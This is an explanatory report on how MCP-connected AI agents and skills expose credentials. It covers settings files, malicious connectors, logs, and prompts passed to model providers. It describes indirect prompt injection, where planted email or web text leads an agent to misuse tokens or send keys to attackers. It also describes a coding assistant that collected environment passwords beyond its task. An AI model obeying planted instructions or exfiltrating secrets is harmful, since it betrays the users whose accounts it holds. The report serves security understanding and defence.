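# How AI agents connected to online services leak API tokens and chain calls into unauthorised actions

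## How an AI agent is connected to online services

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. Developers train the model on large amounts of writing to continue a piece of text. The model can only produce text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. In an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot can write a holiday plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel.

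An AI agent uses services run by other companies, and those services require proof that a request comes from someone with permission. The proof is a credential, usually a string of characters that the software around the model stores and sends to the service. An attacker can steal that string or get the agent to use it for a purpose its owner never approved.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a small furniture company has an assistant of this kind. The office manager has connected it to the company's email, cloud storage and customer database, and to the payment service the company uses to pay suppliers and refund customers. The software that lets an agent call an outside service is called a connector, and this assistant has four.

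Programmers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. In November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Kong and colleagues count OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the hundreds of firms that adopted it. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools, each of which does one thing, such as finding a customer or sending an email. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 servers on public platforms and found 12,230 tools, about nine per server. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The figure is self-reported, and automated systems probably make many of the downloads, so it is a poor guide to how many people have a connected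 agent.

One afternoon the manager types a question: which email address do we have for Calder Joinery?

The host, the application that contains the model and runs the connectors, gathers a list of tools before the model sees the manager's question. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The customer database might offer a tool called find_customer that accepts a customer's name. The host passes the descriptions and the question to the model together.

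The model then writes a tool call, a short structured record containing the name of the tool, find_customer, and the input, "Calder Joinery". Writing the record does not itself carry out any action. The host passes it to the connector, which turns it into a web request and attaches the credential. For servers that clients reach over the web, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the connector to include the credential in the header of every request. The model supplies the customer's name but not the credential, which it never receives if the connector is well built.

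The server first checks the credential. It rejects one that has expired or that came from another server's issuer, and it refuses any operation the credential does not cover. The request for Calder Joinery's record passes these checks, so the server looks up the record and replies. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment can also involve databases, internal systems and other companies' services downstream. MCP forbids a server to pass on the token it received, so a server that calls one of those services needs a separate credential for it.

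The host receives the reply and adds it to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next words. The model can now answer the manager or write another tool call, perhaps to email Calder Joinery at the address it has just received. A call chain is a sequence in which the result of one call is used in the next. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP has kept no session between calls. If a server needs to link one call to the next, it returns an identifier that the model copies into the later call. The context therefore holds much of the information that links the calls in a chain, and anything that enters the context can affect the calls that follow.

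Whether a person sees any of this depends on the host. The *Tools* specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that the host show the inputs before sending them, but the protocol leaves the design of the interface open. Zhao and colleagues describe hosts in an auto-execution mode, where the whole chain can run without anyone looking.

Skills are another way to extend an agent. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that the agent loads to perform a task, such as following the company's procedure for month-end invoicing. Whereas an MCP server runs as a separate program and returns a result, a skill adds its instructions directly to the agent's context as directions to follow. Its scripts typically run on the agent's own machine, with access to whatever the agent can reach there.

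### Keys, tokens and the consent screen

The assistant has more than one type of credential. For the payment service it has an API key, a fixed secret string that identifies a program to a service and usually stays valid until someone revokes it. The manager copied the key from the payment service's website into the settings of a connector that runs on an office computer. Under MCP's guidance, local connectors like this one should take credentials from the environment, the set of values that an operating system gives a program when it starts.

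Email, storage and the customer database use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act in another service without giving it a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. An application had to store the user's password and gained access to everything it opened. The user could not cut off one application without changing the password, which cut off all the others too, and a break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected. In the paper's example of how OAuth works, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photographs from a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service its own credential.

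When the furniture company's manager clicks a button to connect the cloud storage, the assistant's software opens the storage provider's sign-in page in a browser, so the password goes to the provider and never to the assistant. A consent screen then names the application and lists what it wants to do, such as "view your files" and "create and edit files". Each item corresponds to a scope, a label on the resulting token that specifies which kinds of action the token permits, such as files:read. Under the companion standard on bearer tokens, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), scopes are meant for programs and not for display. Each service defines its own scopes, and the provider paraphrases them on the consent screen.

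When the user clicks "allow", the provider sends the browser back to the assistant's software with a short code. The software then exchanges the code directly with the provider for an access token, a credential that gives limited access, usually for a short time. Using a code keeps the token out of the browser, where other programs might see it. MCP also requires the software to prove that it is the same software that began the process, and to name the server the token is for. Servers must reject tokens issued for use elsewhere.

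Jones and Hardt's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. The provider may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the software uses to obtain new access tokens, so the manager does not have to return to the consent screen every hour. Under Hardt's standard, the software sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, never to the service that holds the data, and the new access tokens can have the same scope as the old one or a narrower scope. A refresh token is usually more useful to a thief than an access token, because it can go on producing access tokens after the first has expired.

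The manager consented once, to general types of action. The permission "Send email on your behalf" covers both a reply to Calder Joinery and a message to a stranger. The consent screen did not let her specify recipients, amounts or reasons, so the token contains no limits on them.

MCP sends access tokens as bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Jones and Hardt explain that the holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so security depends on keeping the token from others in storage and in transit. They advise against putting a token in a web address because servers tend to log web addresses. Anyone who obtains an API key that a program sends as a plain string can also use it, and such keys often have no expiry date.

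### Why a model follows text that it should only read

The manager's question, the tool descriptions and the customer's record all reach the model as one run of text. Older software can keep commands and content apart. For example, a database can receive a query and a customer's name through separate channels, and it will then treat the name as a name even if somebody has typed a command into the field. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns developers not to assume that a prompt offers the same separation, because current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's explanation that a model predicts the most likely next piece of text from the text so far, and that prompt injection may never be curable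 in the way SQL injection was.

Developers label each stretch of the context by role, with one label for the user's words and another for a tool's output, and they train the model to give the tool's output less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) treats these labels as the intended defence and examines why it keeps failing. Part of the reason is that a model can do well in training by memorising what attacks tend to look like, without learning to tell whose text it is processing. Some models score almost perfectly on standard tests of resistance, yet the paper cites experiments in which human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence routinely succeeded close to 100% of the time. Those experiments measure what a determined attacker can achieve, so they do not mean that a model will follow every stray command in an email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of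 Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels and warnings are good engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model then follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it. At the furniture company, the obvious place to plant instructions is the inbox, because anyone can write to it. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and one of them contains a paragraph aimed at the assistant. The assistant has tools for the customer database and the payment service as well as for email.

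Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve the whole problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still become a tool's input when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an invoice might contain the wrong bank account number but no instructions for the assistant. If the manager asks the assistant to pay it, the money goes to the wrong account.

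Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

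Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and could not indicate which of them it meant to use. His remedy was to hand a program the permission and the name of the file as a single object, so that output for the user could go only where the user had the right to put it. The assistant is worse placed. Its tokens carry the company's authority while the text in its context may come from anybody, and the tool call it writes contains a tool name, some inputs and a few details about the client software. No part of the call records whose words prompted it. The NCSC, as ITPro reports, prefers the phrase "inherently confusable deputy", and The Record notes its view that the traditional fixes do not carry over to language models. (The Model Context Protocol (2026) also uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for attacks that use stolen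 authorization codes against a server standing between users and another company's service.)

### Two failures that leave the same log

The company can now lose control of its customer database in two ways. Someone can steal the credential from the assistant's software and use it elsewhere. Thieves have taken such tokens in bulk from firms that run integrations for many customers. Alternatively, the credential can stay where the manager put it while planted text leads the assistant to misuse it, either by making a call that nobody at the company wanted or by making several calls that are harmless individually but leak data when combined.

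The database keeps a log, which the company would check afterwards. The entries below are invented, but they contain the kind of information a service can record from the request alone.

| What actually happened | Application in the log | Action in the log | Result of the token check | Network address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for Calder Joinery's address | The assistant | Read customer record | Valid, scope sufficient | The assistant's |
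| A thief sends the same request with a copied token | The assistant | Read customer record | Valid, scope sufficient | The thief's |
| Planted text in an email prompts the request | The assistant | Read customer record | Valid, scope sufficient | The assistant's |

A thief's access looks normal because the service checks the token but cannot check who is using it. Jones and Hardt's standard provides errors for a token that is expired, revoked or malformed and for one whose scope is too small. It has none for a token used by the wrong person, because the protocol lets anyone who holds a bearer token use it. The network address might reveal the thief if the service records it and somebody compares it with the usual one, though an assistant that runs in a large data centre may not have one usual address. Sudden requests for ten thousand records would also stand out, but a patient thief can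 avoid this by taking them slowly.

When an agent is misused, the request still comes from the expected address. The company's assistant sent it through the company's connector, under a permission that the manager granted. No one asked for the request, but the only evidence of that is on the agent's side, in the conversation and the email that the model had in its context at the time. If the host does not keep them, they cannot be recovered from the service's log. The user may not notice anything either. In an attack that Zhao and colleagues describe, the user asks for recent posts on a topic and gets them, while the agent sends a file of API keys to a stranger in the background.

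If an access token is stolen, the manager can shut out the thief by revoking it and the refresh token behind it. She can also revoke both tokens after a misuse, but to keep using the assistant she will have to connect it again. The new token will go to the same software, reading the same inbox, so the misuse could happen again.

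## Keys left in files, settings and connector software

The furniture company's payment key stays in a settings file on an office computer even when no one is using the assistant. A thief who can read that file can take the key without tricking the model, and the theft leaves no trace in the conversation. Developers also leave keys in a connector's source code, in its environment variables, and on servers that accept requests from anyone.

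### Source code, settings files and the environment

Writing the key into the connector's code is the quickest way to make it work, because the connector runs as soon as someone installs it and the developer doesn't have to build a step that asks for a key. But anyone who can read the code can read the key, including the public if the developer publishes the connector on a code-sharing site such as GitHub. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a spreadsheet connector whose published code contained a key to Google's Gemini model in plain text. The key still worked, so strangers could run up charges on the owner's account. A skill whose scripts contain a key has the same problem.

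Keys that leak this way can remain usable for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined websites rather than connectors and found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services. The exposed keys had been public for an average of 12 months.

When many people install a connector, each usually needs their own key. They paste it into a settings file, and the host passes it to the connector at start-up. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report by the identity company Okta, describes a GitHub connector that stops with an error if the file does not contain a personal access token, a long-lived string that a user creates for programs to use in place of a password.

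These files are plain text, and their permissions are often loose. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that any user of a Mac could read the settings file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. Winterford and colleagues found the same permissions on the files of two code editors, Cursor and VS Code. Another user would also need permission to enter the folders above the file, so the file's own permissions do not prove that everyone on the machine can open it. Malicious software running under the owner's account can open these files anyway. Vidar and Atomic, two common password-stealing programs, already search the folders where these applications keep their settings. Backup software may also copy the files to cloud storage.

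Trail of Bits also found that an unofficial connector for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file that other users could read and, on some systems, overwrite. An attacker who replaced the token with their own could cause the victim to save confidential designs in the attacker's account.

Some hosts also read a settings file from a project's folder. If the developer uploads the project to GitHub, any key in that file may go with it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, attributes part of the problem to setup guides. Guides for popular connectors show users how to put a key in the command that starts the connector, or in the settings file that developers upload with their code. The connector directory mcp.so displays example settings submitted by developers, and *A First Look at the Security Issues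 in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identifies these examples as another place where developers can accidentally publish their own tokens.

MCP recommends that local connectors take their keys from the environment, which keeps the keys out of the code, but the values are often stored in a plain text file. Oliveira and Fiser collected the code of 19,402 MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro and reported in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* that 9,294 of them (48%) recommended a .env file, a text file of values that a program loads into its environment when it starts. The alternative was to write the key into a JSON settings file. Running the connector in a container, an isolated package with its own files, does not hide the key either. Winterford and colleagues showed that a user with access to the container software can display the values with one command.

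Convenience accounts for much of this. Winterford and colleagues point to an unofficial connector for Atlassian's workplace software that uses a stored password if it finds one, even when an OAuth credential is also available. Its developers say openly that they put convenience ahead of security. Atlassian's own remote connector accepts only OAuth. Often, though, a connector's developer has to use a fixed key because the service offers nothing else.

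### Servers that answer strangers

A company can also run a connector on a server for several people to share. The server then holds the key to the database or cloud account behind it. If the server does not require callers to log in, a stranger who finds its address can use the key without seeing it, because the server attaches it to every request. The database's log records the stranger's requests under the connector's usual account.

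In *MCP Security*, TrendAI (a name under which Trend Micro publishes some of its research) reported 492 MCP servers with neither a login nor encrypted traffic. These servers offered 1,402 tools, more than 90% of which gave direct read access to the data behind them. At least eight of the servers could create, change or delete resources in a cloud account. In a later scan, TrendAI counted 1,467 exposed servers. Use of MCP was also growing quickly, so the higher count does not mean that a larger share of servers was open. Oliveira and Fiser show that listings on mcp.so rose from 714 to 16,098 in the first half of 2025.

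Later studies tried to measure the share and got very different results. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) contacted 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% let any caller use their tools without credentials. However, an open server may hold nothing private. In a random sample of the open servers, the researchers reported one that returned real sensitive information.

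*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 servers, including many that have no remote version, for settings such as a disabled login or a program that accepts connections from any network. Nearly one in ten had such a setting, or 6.83% after correcting for false alarms. Including connectors that run only on a user's laptop lowers the rate, since they have less reason to accept outside connections.

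*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. Some of these may still have required a fixed key, so the share open to everyone may be lower. The study also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so counts of exposed servers go out of date quickly.

### What the surveys of keys measure

For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) searched GitHub for MCP servers on behalf of Astrix, which sells credential management for software and agents. He downloaded the README files, which explain how to install and run a program, from 5,205 repositories. He then had a language model decide whether each repository contained a real server and what kind of credential the server needed. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server.

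Winterford and colleagues studied plugins that connect Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, to other companies' security products. They recorded how each plugin logs in, using its published description file, but do not say how many they examined. For these plugins, the customer's credentials are on Microsoft's servers rather than a developer's laptop.

| Study | Whose login it describes | Fixed keys or passwords | OAuth | Remainder |
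|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | The connector's, to the service behind it | 53% | 8.5% | 26.4% unknown, about 12% no credential |
| Winterford and colleagues | Copilot's, to a security product | 75% API key, 20% password | 5% | None |
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | The agent's, to a remote connector | 29% | 30.45% | 40.55% no login |

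The table's OAuth figures for 2025 (8.5%) and 2026 (30%) are not comparable. Skverer counted the credentials that connectors use to reach other services, while the 2026 study counted how remote connectors check their callers. A connector can require OAuth from every caller and still use one permanent key to reach its database.

Skverer's figure that 88% of servers need credentials is also uncertain. He says the model was probably inaccurate on that yes-or-no question, and some README files may mention credentials only in passing. More than a quarter of the servers fell into the unknown group. Among those whose credential type the model could identify, about 86% used fixed keys. GitHub's search returned the most popular repositories first, so the sample favours them. He also found that 79% of the API keys came from environment variables, which agrees with what Trend Micro found in the code.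 These findings describe how developers intended people to set up the connectors and don't show that any key leaked.

GitGuardian scans public GitHub for strings that look like credentials, and in 2025 it found 24,008 unique ones in MCP-related configuration files. It tested them where it could, and 2,117 (8.8% of the total) worked when it found them. According to GitGuardian's summary of the report, 19.2% of the working ones were Google API keys and 14% were login strings for PostgreSQL databases. Anyone with such a login string can open the database directly, with whatever rights its owner gave that login.

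The 24,008 figure includes keys that failed the test. Some of these may have expired, while others may belong to services that GitGuardian cannot test. Even a working key may open only a test account, and GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets pose little risk. GitGuardian does not say how many configuration files it searched, so the count gives no leak rate for MCP users. The count also does not show whether a thief found any of the keys.

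The figure also leaves out private code, where developers are less careful. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. But MCP files account for a small part of a much older problem. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds on public GitHub in 2025, more than a thousand times the number in MCP files. Owners are slow to disable exposed secrets. Of those that worked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

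### A project that starts its own connector

A local connector's settings file names a program for the host to start, so whoever writes the file chooses a program that will run on the user's machine. This is harmless when the user wrote the file, but a project downloaded from the internet may include its own settings file.

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, read connector settings from a file in whatever project the programmer had open. *MCP Auto-Execution*, the original disclosure by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how this could give a stranger the programmer's credentials without involving the language model. The attacker could publish a project, or propose a change to a popular one, with a settings file that listed a malicious program as a connector. When the programmer opened the project in VS Code and activated Amazon Q, it started the program without asking. Programs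 normally inherit the environment variables of whatever starts them, and Amazon Q passed on the programmer's full set, which often includes cloud credentials and API keys. In Wiz's test, the planted program used the programmer's Amazon cloud session to look up the account's identity and sent the answer to an outside server.

Wiz and Amazon disagree about whether the programmer had to trust the folder before the attack could work. VS Code can ask whether the user trusts a newly opened folder, but Wiz says that no such check prevented the attack. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, says that the attack worked only if the user trusted the folder when prompted. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, gives the same account as Amazon and reports a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. In both accounts, Amazon Q did not ask about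 the connector itself, so a programmer who trusted a folder to work on its code had not knowingly agreed to run an unknown program with her cloud credentials.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, Amazon released a fix on 12 May, and both companies published their accounts in late June. Amazon Q now shows a warning before it starts a connector from a project's settings. Wiz recommends giving each connector only the parts of the environment it needs, but does not mention any such change in Amazon's fix. If the connector still inherits the whole environment, a programmer who clicks through the warning is as exposed as before the fix.

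Amazon's bulletin covers a second flaw, in how Amazon Q handled symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A malicious project could contain a link to a file outside the folder the user had trusted, and Amazon Q did not check where the link led. Version 1.65.0 of the underlying software fixed the flaw Wiz found, but users need version 1.69.0 to be safe from both. Wiz lists related flaws in the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf.

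### A connector that copied the mail

The user can also install the malicious connector on purpose, believing it to be genuine. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had its own connector on GitHub but not on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. In September 2025 someone published a copy on npm called postmark-mcp. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied the publisher on every email the connector sent.

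Secondary accounts differ on what the package took. Koi, the security company that discovered it, reported that it copied emails. Koi listed password resets among the data at risk, meaning the emails that companies send to customers who have forgotten a password. The added line did not collect keys or reset passwords. Semgrep's separate analysis, *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), also found "no secret stealing (not this time)". A key was exposed if somebody had written it in an email, and Postmark, which said its own service was unaffected, advised users to consider replacing any credentials they had sent that way.

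The number of victims is much less certain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, assuming that a fifth were in active use, guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the publisher between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads and a first upload on 15 September, ten days before Koi's disclosure, so the package had days to earn trust rather than the months that Koi's warning suggests. The publisher deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies people had already installed.

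In this case the credential stayed where the user had put it, and the model did what the user asked. Postmark would have received a valid request with one extra recipient. The publisher changed the connector's behaviour after the user had approved it.

Connectors from official sources are not always safe. Postmark users would have been safe with the genuine connector from GitHub, as Semgrep says, but in November 2025 OSV (2025), a public database of flaws in open-source software, listed three versions of Postman's official connector as malicious. Postman makes tools for testing APIs and is unrelated to Postmark. The entry links the three versions to Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through npm packages and searched computers for credentials.

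GitGuardian analysed the data that Shai-Hulud 2 took from 6,943 machines, more than half of them automated build servers. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a user who deletes a key from a connector's settings file has probably left copies elsewhere on the machine.

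## How a key enters the model's text and where it is copied

A well-built connector keeps the key out of the model's context, but the key can still get in if a user pastes it into the conversation, the agent opens a file that contains it, or a script prints it. Once the key is in the context, the agent makes more copies of it, some of them on other companies' computers.

### Pasting, reading and printing

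Suppose the furniture company's payment connector stops working and the manager asks the assistant for help. She copies the connector's settings, including the payment key, into the conversation. Only the faulty setting is relevant, but the host adds her whole message to the model's context.

An agent can also fetch a key that nobody mentioned. Coding agents look through a project's files to learn how it works, and a settings file may list a database's address on one line and its password on the next. An agent that opens the file for the address usually reads the password too.

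*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports such a case from NordLayer, a business network security company. Over ten sessions, a coding assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files and leaked passwords for live systems and HR tokens. Udinmwen also describes a routine code review in which an assistant could not find its configuration file and instead collected all the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. Moving keys from a file to the environment, as MCP recommends for local connectors, does not protect them from an agent that can list the environment.

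Udinmwen blames the repetition on agents' lack of institutional memory. A new session normally starts with a new context, so a warning given in one session is missing from the next unless the host has saved it. The assistant also admitted the leak, but a model can write a false admission, so a record of the files it opened would be better evidence.

Scripts put keys in the context by printing them. Developers often add a line that prints a value to the screen to check it. This does little harm if only the developer sees the screen. When an agent runs the same script, its software captures the printed text and passes it to the model, which needs the output to tell whether the script worked.

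The key is then in the same text as any instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page, and the model may follow an instruction to repeat it. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), Rich Harang of Nvidia told developers that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it."

### What 17,022 skills leaked

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills expose credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 current and past skills in a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, taken on 12 February 2026. They counted a credential as leaked if it was exposed to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed for its stated job. By this definition, a weather skill can send its key to the weather service without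 leaking it, but it leaks the key if it also prints it.

The researchers began with static tests, which examine a program without running it. They searched for terms and patterns linked to credentials, such as the opening characters of an AWS key, which narrowed the sample to about half. They then checked what each skill did with the credential. In the written instructions, they looked for sentences near the credential that told the agent to send, store or log it, and for wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick a user into giving up a password. In the code, they looked for credentials passed to commands that print, write to a file or send data over a network. After these checks, 3,156 skills remained.

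The researchers ran each of the 3,156 skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can be observed safely. The sandbox contained Claude Code and mock credentials that resembled real AWS and OpenAI keys. The researchers put the mock keys in environment variables, settings files and the skill's own login parameters, where users put real keys. Each mock key had a marker unique to one skill, so the researchers could trace it if it appeared in network traffic, an unexpected file or printed output.

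Each skill ran its ordinary task three times, then ran three more times on material, such as a web page, that contained planted instructions to reveal the key. A skill stayed in the study if it exposed a credential in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with planted instructions. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that met this test and compared each one's behaviour with its documentation.

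| Runs in which the skill exposed a credential | Legitimate use | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two ordinary runs, none with planted instructions | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| At least two ordinary runs, and at least one with planted instructions | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| At most one ordinary run, and at least one with planted instructions | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Total | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The 907 legitimate skills sent a credential to a service that they had declared and needed. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials and had a total of 1,708 security issues. Chen and colleagues attributed 84.0% of the leaking skills to careless developers and 16.0% to malicious ones. If the same rate held across the whole marketplace, it would contain about 5,200 leaking skills. This rate is for published skills, and a user's risk depends on which ones they install.

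Printing or logging caused 1,007 (73.5%) of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. For example, one skill connects an agent to Google Workspace, Google's email and office software. After the user signs in, the skill's script prints a record containing both the access token and the refresh token. The agent's software adds that record to the context, so anyone who can question the agent can ask it for the tokens. The researchers also obtained them in the sandbox through planted instructions. The leak is more serious because it includes the refresh token, which lasts longer than the access token.

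Another 249 of the careless issues were credentials written directly into a skill's files. Some developers had evidently published scripts they wrote for their own use. One web-scraping skill attached its developer's login cookies to every request it made, so everyone who installed the skill received them.

Malicious skills were fewer but did more at once. One advertised weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. Of the 337 issues in the malicious group, more than half gave an attacker remote control of the computer and another third were attempts to disguise code, so the total of 1,708 mixes leaked credentials with other security problems.

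Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6%, were exploitable in normal running without special privileges. They describe this in the abstract as a share of credentials, but they counted skills. "Normal running" also includes runs in which skills read planted instructions. Only 283 of the leaking skills exposed a credential in two or more of their three ordinary runs, so at least 183 of the 466 did so in one at most. The evidence that these skills are exploitable comes mainly from the runs with planted instructions. This is still a realistic danger for a skill that reads web pages or email, but an attacker must first plant instructions there.

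The study used fake keys in a sandbox and counted a key that appeared in printed output as exposed, even if nobody outside had seen it. It could therefore show that a key had come within an attacker's reach, but not how many users had lost a real one.

The 3.1% may also be too low. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth, and it stopped tracking a secret once the program copied it into another variable. A skill written to misbehave only under certain conditions could also have behaved well in all six runs. The rate might be higher or lower on other marketplaces.

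### History, logs, memory and generated code

Once a key is in the context, the agent's ordinary features copy it. Many hosts save each conversation so the user can return to it, which puts the key in the history. Developers often log every tool call and its result to trace errors. If the company collects those logs on a central server, the key goes there too, and more employees can probably read that server than can read the manager's settings file.

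A skill can put a key in the logs without printing it. In 77 of the skills that Chen and colleagues examined, the developer passed credentials through an exposed channel, such as the command that starts a script. Other programs on the computer can see that command, and the agent's software may record it. Five skills left secrets in places such as temporary files and command histories. One, which packaged Mac applications, wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every program can read on most Unix systems. A program that copied the key before the skill deleted it could have signed software in the developer's name.

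Memory can carry a key into later conversations. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the US think tank New America, describes memory as how an agent carries context across sessions. The agent might save a note on how it fixed the payment connector and include the working settings, with the key among them. Whenever the host loads that note, the key returns to the context, perhaps alongside an email from a stranger, even if the manager has deleted the original conversation. This risk follows from how memory works, but the sandbox tests of skills did not measure it.

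The model can also write the key into a program. If the manager asks for a script that issues refunds and the payment key is in the context, the model may include the key in the code, and she might then share the script with a colleague or upload it. Of the 107 skills in the study with credentials written into their files, about 72% had signs of AI assistance in their development records, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude. The developers may still have typed the credentials themselves, and without the rate of AI assistance among skills that did not leak, it is unclear whether 72% is unusually high.

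Tool calls can also send the key to other companies. An agent that searches the web for an error message containing the key may include the whole message in its query, which sends the key to the search company. The manager cannot undo any of this by deleting her first message. Similarly, when a developer removes a key from a published skill, the key may remain in copies that other people have made.

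### What the model's provider receives

Unless the user runs the model on their own hardware, the host sends the context to the provider, the company that runs the model. The model does not retain the conversation between requests, so the host normally resends all of it for every reply and tool call. If the manager pastes a key at the start of a task that takes thirty steps, the provider may receive the key thirty times.

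Providers commonly keep what they receive. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* lists training, abuse monitoring and ordinary operations among the reasons, and says that some providers keep prompts for days and others for months or indefinitely. (A prompt, here, is everything the host sends to the model in one request.)

A stored conversation can also become public. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets* describes a working AWS key linked to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations used for training and research. Truffle Security found about 18 mirrored copies. This single case shows that a pasted key can reach public training data, but not how often that happens.

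Many requests pass through more than one company on the way to a model. A router such as OpenRouter gives developers one account for many models and forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. On some marketplaces, resellers compete to handle requests at the lowest price. Each company on the route can usually read the prompt, because models ordinarily cannot process encrypted text.

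### Two million prompts with fake secrets

From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services to see what happens to prompts along these routes. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a unique web address, a fake login and a working AWS key to an empty account. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it showed which prompt had leaked and which model and route it had been sent to.

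Thieves stole bait keys from at least three hosting providers. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post that quotes Moore's report of 19 November, dates the earliest theft to mid-July and the largest, of a couple of hundred AWS keys, to late October. The thieves often tested the keys within hours. They then listed the account's storage, searched the services where AWS customers keep other secrets, and tried to create new users. In all, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos reported it.

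Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The thieves must therefore have been copying requests as they arrived, so they could have stolen a user's key even from a request that failed.

Other leaks did not require a break-in. Cybernews reports that several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using the platform's standard logging. Dragos also found that some US providers had passed prompts to AI organisations in China, where one of the planted links appeared in a company's internal chat. Other links received visits months after the single request that contained them. Under30CEO adds that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the researchers could not identify, so a customer may be unable to find out who handled a prompt.

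Three is the minimum number of breaches, because a thief who copied prompts without trying the keys or opening the links would have left no sign, and neither would a reseller that quietly stored the prompts. An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because an automated system that checks prompts for abuse might also open links, but it would have no reason to try to create new users in somebody's AWS account.

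These results do not give a failure rate for resellers or providers, because only some of the two million prompts went through the providers that thieves had entered. The experiment also does not measure how often real prompts contain keys, because Dragos planted the fake ones. However, the provider handled real customers' requests alongside the test prompts, and Dragos concluded that the thieves had almost certainly copied those as well.

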